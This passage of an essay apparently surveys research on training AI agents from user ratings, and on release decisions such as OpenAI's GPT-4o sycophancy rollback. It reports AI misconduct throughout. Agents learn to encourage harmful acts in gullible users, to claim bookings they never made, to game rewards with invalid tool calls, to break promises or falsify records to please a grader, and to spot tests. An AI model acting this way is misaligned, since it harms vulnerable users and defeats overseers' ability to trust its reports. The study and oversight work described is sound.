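The team now aims for a win rate of about 60%. It treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a danger sign, so it can reject a candidate for scoring too high. This makes sense if a very high score is more likely to come from a mistake in the reward model than from a sudden improvement in quality. The team followed the rule for versions 13 to 15, and engagement rose again. However, the rule is based on a single failure. The team also changed its training data and annotator instructions after version 12, so the threshold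 may not be the only reason engagement rose.

The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to late September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices in 72.5% of September's comparisons of logged conversations, but in only 57.2% of October's. Guessing would get 50%. If a team used the same reward model to measure quality for a year, the model's predictions could become little better than guessing.

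### Why thumbs predictors make poor training targets

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up. These did well as measures in a small study, where their scores rose from version 7 to version 12 and correlated highly with those of the reward model based on annotators. But those versions include the failed one, and the researchers found four biases that made the predictors unsuitable as a reward in reinforcement learning.

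Delayed ratings biased the predictor toward long answers over clarifying questions, because the questions seldom got a thumbs up. The predictor also learned to reward pleasantries, because people often gave ratings at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The ratio of positive to negative marks also varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor could do well by identifying the activity without assessing the answer. Finally, it gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns, which the latest answer had not caused.

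All four patterns reflect how people actually click, and they do little to distort a comparison between two versions that say goodbye equally often. They become a problem when training can make the agent say goodbye more often. The team therefore used the thumbs predictor only to help rank candidate answers when assembling training examples.

Removing a bias from the reward model may not be enough either. In one experiment, the researchers deleted all emojis from answers before scoring them, so adding emojis could not raise the agent's score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the agent copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

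### Engagement and benefit

CharacterFlywheel's stated target was engagement, which is not the same as benefit to the user. Someone who chats until three in the morning adds to engagement depth, while one who takes a character's advice and phones a friend instead may reduce it. A team building an entertainment product has good reason to want users to come back, but a seven-day rise in use doesn't show whether those users are glad they did.

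Some of the improvement does look substantive. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Unnecessary refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5% during the project. Performance fell in areas that mattered less to the product. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for Meta's general-purpose model of the same size. These figures measure the agent's answers and don't show whether a person who spent more time with a character was better off for it.

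### Simulated users who reward bad answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early controlled demonstration of what can go wrong. The researchers started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers positive or negative feedback. The researchers trained the model on that feedback, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated these steps.

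They chose four settings where they expected trouble:

- *Therapy-talk.* Users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave better feedback when the agent supported them. The agent learned to encourage them.
- *Booking assistance.* The agent's booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see that. The agent learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
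- *Advice on actions.* Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who did so had a good experience at first. The agent learned to leave out the risks.
- *Political questions.* The agent learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters.

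In another version of therapy-talk, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent. The trained agent gave the 2% harmful encouragement and the rest sensible advice. The researchers report that the result didn't depend on telling the agent that these users were gullible, so other differences between the groups were enough to produce it.

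This would barely show in a rating trend. If approval among the 2% of users who are susceptible rose from 20% to 90%, the overall rate would rise by 1.4 points, which most teams would take as a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it either, because the agent trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as the original model.

The fixes were disappointing. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harm in therapy-talk, even when it made up 75% of the data. It improved scores on the standard tests, so a team could have thought it had solved the problem. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the agent from lying about bookings, but the agent learned to steer people away from booking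 instead. That is harder to catch, because it can be reasonable to ask whether someone really wants to visit New York in bad weather.

One objection is that the researchers built the result into the simulation by instructing the simulated users to reward bad answers. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback doesn't represent most real users, and call the advice setting unrealistic, but they reply that only a small minority needs to give such feedback for training to produce bad answers, as the 2% experiment shows. They also argue that running the study on real people would have been expensive and perhaps unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgments taught models to mislead the people judging them.

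The reply supports the claim that such targeting is possible, but it doesn't show how common it would be. The simulated users in the 2% group consistently rewarded encouragement, and the agent could recognize them from their descriptions. Real people are less consistent and reveal less about themselves, so the same training might take much longer to teach an agent to target them, or might never do so. But real users do seem to give some feedback of this kind, since Anthropic found more positive feedback on conversations that could distort users' beliefs or choices.

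### What happened with real users

In 2025, Han and colleagues published results from real users of Meta's AI assistant, who could mark an answer with a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts. They then used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety to train agents with no weight, a moderate weight or a high weight on hearts, and randomly assigned users to one of these agents.

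| | No weight | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores are also a proxy, because they come from a reward model trained on annotators' judgments. The 9.7% rise is uncertain because its margin of error only just excludes zero. That margin treats every prompt as independent, and multiple prompts from the same person would make the true margin wider. The 28% rise is far too large to be due to chance.

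About one answer in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28% rise means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. Over the same number of answers, the agent with the high weight said "bye" about 2,080 more times. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If that advantage had held, the extra uses of "bye" would explain only about 7% of the extra hearts. Most of the gain therefore probably came from something else, and Han and colleagues found a more cheerful tone throughout. The two agents trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

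Before this training, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in A/B tests across ten earlier versions, none of them trained for hearts. It still predicted the direction of change afterwards, since both trained agents got more hearts. The researchers had generally found hearts and helpfulness to be positively correlated, but that relationship broke down in this training. Helpfulness fell as they put more weight on hearts.

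Han and colleagues found nothing as alarming as an agent that encourages drug use. But they looked for changes mainly by measuring sentiment and reading examples, which they say lacks the coverage to catch finer changes. They could easily have missed an agent that treated 2% of users badly. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so a team looking for targeting should start there.

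### Coding agents trained on live responses

Optimising for user feedback should be safer in coding, since users can often run the code and see whether it works. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding agent on users' responses. Cursor turns these responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. In A/B tests, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which may explain some of the users' greater satisfaction.

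The agent learned at least two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. The agent began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the count. If an agent succeeds at 80 tasks out of 100 and makes an invalid call on half of the other 20, its measured success rate rises from 80% to 89%. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

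The agent also gamed its reward by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs predictor, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions. Both problems came from how each team scored turns that produced no finished answer.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because users with work to do will complain. They treat each attempt to cheat as a bug report. That is fair for faults that users or dashboards can detect, such as the sharp fall in editing, but users can't complain about a security hole they haven't noticed.

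An acceptance rate can also rise because the agent attempts less. Cursor reports that live training of its autocomplete model led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and people typed as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to ignore, but they did not get 28% more useful code.

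*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, provides better evidence of gains in substance. The team trained a model on logged sessions with coding agents, in which stretches of the agent's work were labeled positive, neutral or negative. The training aimed to produce more work like the positive stretches and less like the negative ones. The team then tested the model on coding benchmarks instead of asking whether users liked it. The model succeeded on 59.8% of tasks on a public benchmark of software repairs, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same kind of data. On an internal benchmark, the rates were 28.1% and 14.8%.

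The negative examples were useful for more than showing what to avoid, evidently because an agent's failed session contains a lot of competent work. In a simpler method that only changed how much weight each stretch got, discarding the negative examples lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. Reducing their weight by a fifth instead raised it to 44.4%.

The Qwen Team nevertheless argues that no fixed reward stays effective as an agent improves, so it has to keep rebuilding its checks. Its evidence comes mainly from automated tests, which agents can also exploit, for instance by looking up the published solution. It describes users' judgments as relatively robust because they reflect whether the agent was useful. The experiment doesn't test that claim, because the team trained on a fixed set of old logs. An agent trained for many rounds on feedback about its own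 latest behavior would have more opportunity to exploit users' habits.

A team can also train an agent on what users do to its work instead of on their approval. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for code completion at Tencent in *Echo*. Their system records the code before and after the cursor when it makes a suggestion. Once the user has moved on, it treats whatever code is now between those two pieces as the correct completion. Another model trims this code to a suitable length. The acceptance rate in Tencent's product rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

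Flattery can't improve an agent's score under this method, because the target is code that the user wrote or kept. A correction also shows what the answer should have been, which a thumbs down doesn't. The method still depends on users knowing what is right, since a bug that nobody notices becomes part of the target. It also has no obvious equivalent for advice, which users don't edit into a better answer.

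### Learning what the grader rewards

In all of these cases, researchers identified the effects of training by looking for particular behaviors, such as farewells or broken tool calls. An agent might instead learn the more general strategy of working out what its *grader* rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever scores the agent's answers during training. Such an agent would be hard to spot because it would behave exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewarded the right thing.

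Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, devised a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If *f* is one of the styles, the measure is

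(rate of *f* when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (rate of *f* when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please either users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

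They then applied it to successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership at later stages. Its preference between users and the leadership changed comparatively little, so it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to everyone.

The clearest result comes from a test of honesty in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. A late stage of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the two preferences were swapped. For an early stage, the figures were 40% and 24%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter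 account by the same researchers, reports a similar pattern when the model had to decide whether to falsify records.

These were unreleased stages of one model, and the grader in the documents was an automated program, not a user. The study therefore doesn't show that training on ratings has this effect, but it does give a reason to worry that it might. When clicks provide the reward, users are the graders. An agent that has learned to predict clicks will give correct answers where users can check them, but it may give pleasing ones where they can't, and its ratings would be high in both cases.

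As a precaution, a team can keep the agent from knowing which sessions will be rated, for example by choosing whom to ask only after the session ends. The team could also tell the agent in a random half of test sessions that nobody will rate the answer, and have experts compare the two halves without knowing which is which. Lower quality in the half described as unrated would be strong evidence that the agent works for the rating. Finding no drop would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because Højmark and colleagues saw models recognize this kind of statement as a test and choose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

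## Using ratings to decide on a release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users in an A/B test had liked the update, but some of the company's own testers had doubts. The company's account and later reporting make this the best-documented case of a team choosing between ratings and other evidence.

### The GPT-4o update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on more than 40 interviews with current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose a version of ChatGPT to release. Engineers built many candidates and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then tested these with users, who preferred the responses of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

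OpenAI had trained HH with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then picked it over other candidates partly because users liked it. Because both steps favored users' approval, the A/B result is weaker evidence of HH's quality.

Offline tests generally looked good too, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test reports. OpenAI decided the positive signals from users outweighed the testers' doubts, and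 later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to change the system prompt, and on Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Neither account gives the thumbs-up rate after the release, so the average user may still have liked HH even though the most vocal users hated it.

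OpenAI said its early assessment was that several changes, including the thumbs signal, better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model sycophantic in combination. The company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account describes retraining the model with one change removed at a time, which OpenAI would have had to do to find out how much the thumbs signal contributed.

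The rollback didn't fully solve the sycophancy problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because an older version would have been worse at math, science and coding.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account on May 2, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and said that problems such as deception or a bad personality would block a release even if A/B results looked good. Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to stop launches.

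The sycophancy tests appeared within months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the improvement on the fixed set partly reflects that training. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises the worry that such training teaches a model to flatter in ways people don't notice. The A/B results come from real requests, but they would miss subtle flattery if the scoring method missed it.

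This measure has since become harder to follow from outside OpenAI. The contents list of *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for an August update to ChatGPT, has no section on sycophancy, and none is listed among the safety and alignment sections of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI may still run the test without publishing the results. It does publish results on emotional reliance, for which it created a test set in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

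OpenAI also built a broader test of whether its models follow the Model Spec, its published rules for their behavior. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts and later models on 80% to 89%. GPT-5 Thinking, which graded the responses, got the highest score. The test has two or three prompts for each point in the rules (596 prompts for 225 points), so it could easily miss a change in one trait.

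OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model had been expected to be a major improvement at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety said the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within authorized limits and reporting what it had done. Bad behavior can therefore stop a release, although the behavior in this case was deception and overreach rather than flattery.

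With the August update, by contrast, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's policy in deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in live tests, and said it would keep monitoring. This was more defensible than the 2025 decision on HH, because the live evidence concerned the harmful behavior itself rather than users' approval. But OpenAI's report gives no numbers for the live check, and conversations about self-harm are rare enough that a small test could miss a threefold increase in violations. OpenAI had already promised in May, in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), to investigate why offline and live results differ, and it repeated the promise in the August report.

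### A release procedure

Before a test starts, the team should write down its main rating, the smallest gain worth having and its *guardrail measures*, which are separate measures that can block a release even when ratings improve. One example is how often the agent agrees with users' false claims. Each guardrail measure needs a limit and someone with the authority to enforce it. If the team sets the limits after seeing good ratings, it will be tempted to choose limits that the new version passes. A guardrail can also be an upper limit, like Meta's on win rates.

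A guardrail should also be hard to pass with too little data. Suppose the agent agrees with 8% of false claims and the team will accept a rise of up to two percentage points. With 200 test messages per version, the margin of error for the change is more than five points either way, so a harmful rise could easily look like chance. The team should release the new version only if the whole 95% interval for the change lies below the two-point limit. If the true rate hasn't changed, the team needs about 2,900 messages per version for an 80% chance of passing.

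Testers' doubts are harder to turn into a rule. The HH case is a reason to give testers a veto, but nobody has published how often OpenAI's testers disliked an update that turned out to be fine. A reasonable compromise is to delay the release until someone has turned the doubt into something people can count. For HH, OpenAI could have mixed 200 of its responses with 200 from the old version and had people count instances of unearned praise without knowing which version wrote each response. The team should also record each objection and what happened next, so that it learns how often the testers are right.

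The A/B test should include an anchor version as well as the current one. If four releases in a row each raise agreement with false claims by 1.5 points, all four pass a two-point limit, but the total rise is six points. GG shows that this is also a practical concern, since the version OpenAI returned to already had a milder form of the fault.

Next, the team should break down the results by task. Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which found sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and called both subjects exceptions. An average over all tasks could hide a sharp rise in sycophancy on either subject.

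Vulnerable users are even easier to miss. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk. At that rate, an A/B group of 100,000 would include about 70 such people, too few to reveal anything but a drastic change. The team therefore needs separate test conversations, ideally written with clinicians. It should also look at its heaviest users, because in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although their problems may have led them to use it more.

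Someone should then read perhaps 100 highly rated conversations from each version, mixed together and unlabeled. Teams usually read complaints, but if an agent has learned to flatter users, the flattery will appear in the conversations they liked. Complaints can also be used to test accuracy. OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors and counts the errors in the new answers, which an agent can't reduce by being charming.

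The team should keep some users' feedback out of training, such as that of a random 10%, and check whether those users' ratings of the agent improve too. This helps catch an agent that has learned the habits of particular people, but not one that exploits a weakness nearly everyone shares, such as a liking for flattery. So the team also needs a sycophancy test that has never been used as a training reward, preferably with a different grader.

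After the release, the team can leave a small random group of users on the old version for a month or two and compare the groups again, including on ratings that users give some time after the conversation. This check works best if the team has recorded what it expects to find. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to make such predictions. OpenAI takes recent conversations and replaces the old model's last answer with one written by the new model. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behavior before the release and compared them with live traffic afterwards.

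Across several releases, the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and some were off by far more. The method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Like other replays, it doesn't show how a long conversation would develop, although simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates in early trials.

### A worked decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A team compares version 4 with version 5 and has agreed to block the release if agreement with false claims might have risen by more than two points.

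| Measure | Version 4 | Version 5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positivity rate (10,000 ratings each) | 76% | 79% | +3 (± 1.2) |
| Verified task success (2,000 tasks each) | 71% | 71% | 0 (± 2.8) |
| Agreement with users' false claims (3,000 test messages each) | 8% | 14% | +6 (± 1.6) |

Version 5 fails the guardrail, but before acting on that, the team should check that the guardrail measures what it should, because a grader might mistake a polite opening such as "I can see why you'd think that" for agreement. Suppose an expert reads 100 responses from each version that the grader marked as agreement, and finds that 90 of version 4's and 80 of version 5's do agree. The corrected rates are 7.2% and 11.2%, a rise of four points, which is still twice the limit.

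The team then looks at where the extra approval came from. A quarter of the ratings concern personal advice, where positivity rose from 79% to 91%. Everywhere else it stayed at 75%. The false agreements can't directly account for this rise. If one rated conversation in 20 contains a false claim, a six-point increase in agreement affects only 0.3% of rated conversations, so it can raise positivity by at most 0.3 points. More likely, version 5 has become more flattering in general, and agreeing with false claims is one symptom. Reading the highly rated advice conversations should show whether this explanation is right.

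The team should not release version 5. Since task success is flat, users lose little by waiting. If the update combined several changes, the team can remove them one at a time, starting with any reward based on ratings. If the next candidate has a positivity rate of 77% and agrees with 8% of false claims, its gain in ratings is smaller than version 5's, but the team has much better reason to trust it.

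The choice would be harder if task success had risen by five points, because holding back version 5 would deprive users of a better tool. OpenAI faced this choice when it kept GG for its gains in math and coding. The team should first try to release the useful part of the update without the rest. If it is willing to let a large enough gain in task success override the guardrail, it should set the size of that gain before the test.

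Other combinations call for different responses:

| What the measures show | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and task success up, guardrails steady | The agent is better | Release in stages and recheck |
| Ratings up, task success flat, guardrails steady | Users prefer its manner, or the success test misses an improvement | Read highly rated conversations, then release if they look sound |
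| Ratings up, task success down | The agent pleases users while doing worse work | Hold, and look for errors users can't see |
| Ratings down, task success up | The agent is slower or colder, or corrects people more | Fix speed and tone, but keep the corrections |
| Ratings down, task success flat | Users have lost something the tests don't cover | Hold, and read the complaints |
| Guardrail worse offline, steady in live use | The test is unrealistic, or live cases are too rare | Collect more live cases before a full release |

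These explanations are starting points. If ratings fall while task success improves, for instance, the success test could also be rewarding something users don't need.

### Overruling what users want

When the team blocks version 5, it withholds a version that users rated more highly. One objection is that a company shouldn't decide what is good for adults. Some OpenAI employees made a similar argument in 2020, when colleagues worried about people growing attached to Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions that used OpenAI's technology.

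In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after protests, then announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users protested again, although OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o every day. That would be about 800,000 people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025.

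The developer has a stake in the decision too. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Commercial pressure usually favors giving people what they rate highly, so a company that overrules its ratings is at least acting against that pressure.

The objection is largely right on matters of taste. Someone who prefers a warm agent to a brisk one isn't making a mistake, and a team that dislikes exclamation marks should still let users have them. The objection is much weaker when the agent agrees with false claims, because users can't accept an error they haven't noticed, and most participants in Bo's study didn't notice the sycophancy. A team can test this by showing some users both versions' answers with the error pointed out. If they choose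 the accurate answer, blocking version 5 gives them what they want. If they still prefer the agreeable answer, the team has to justify overruling an informed choice.

Following the ratings can also override people's wishes. In April 2025, OpenAI made HH the default for everyone because a small group of users liked it, without giving a say to people who wanted plain answers. OpenAI later admitted that it had explained too little about the changes in its release notes. It has since offered a choice of personalities, which respects more people's preferences than any single default can, though under its *Model Spec* (2025), personalization in ChatGPT should never override principles above the "guideline" level.

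Letting users choose a personality helps people in a crisis less, since someone with delusions may well pick the personality that confirms them. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. The chatbot may not have caused these crises, and most can't be due to HH, which was in service for only a few days. Still, cases like these are a reason a team might refuse to offer some versions at all, however highly users rate them.

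Even when a company is right to withdraw a model, it matters how much notice users get. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that people deserve at least several months to move to another model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI could remove HH overnight because hardly anyone had had time to grow attached to it. GPT-4o had been in use for more than a year when GPT-5 replaced it, so overruling its users meant taking away something they had come to rely on.
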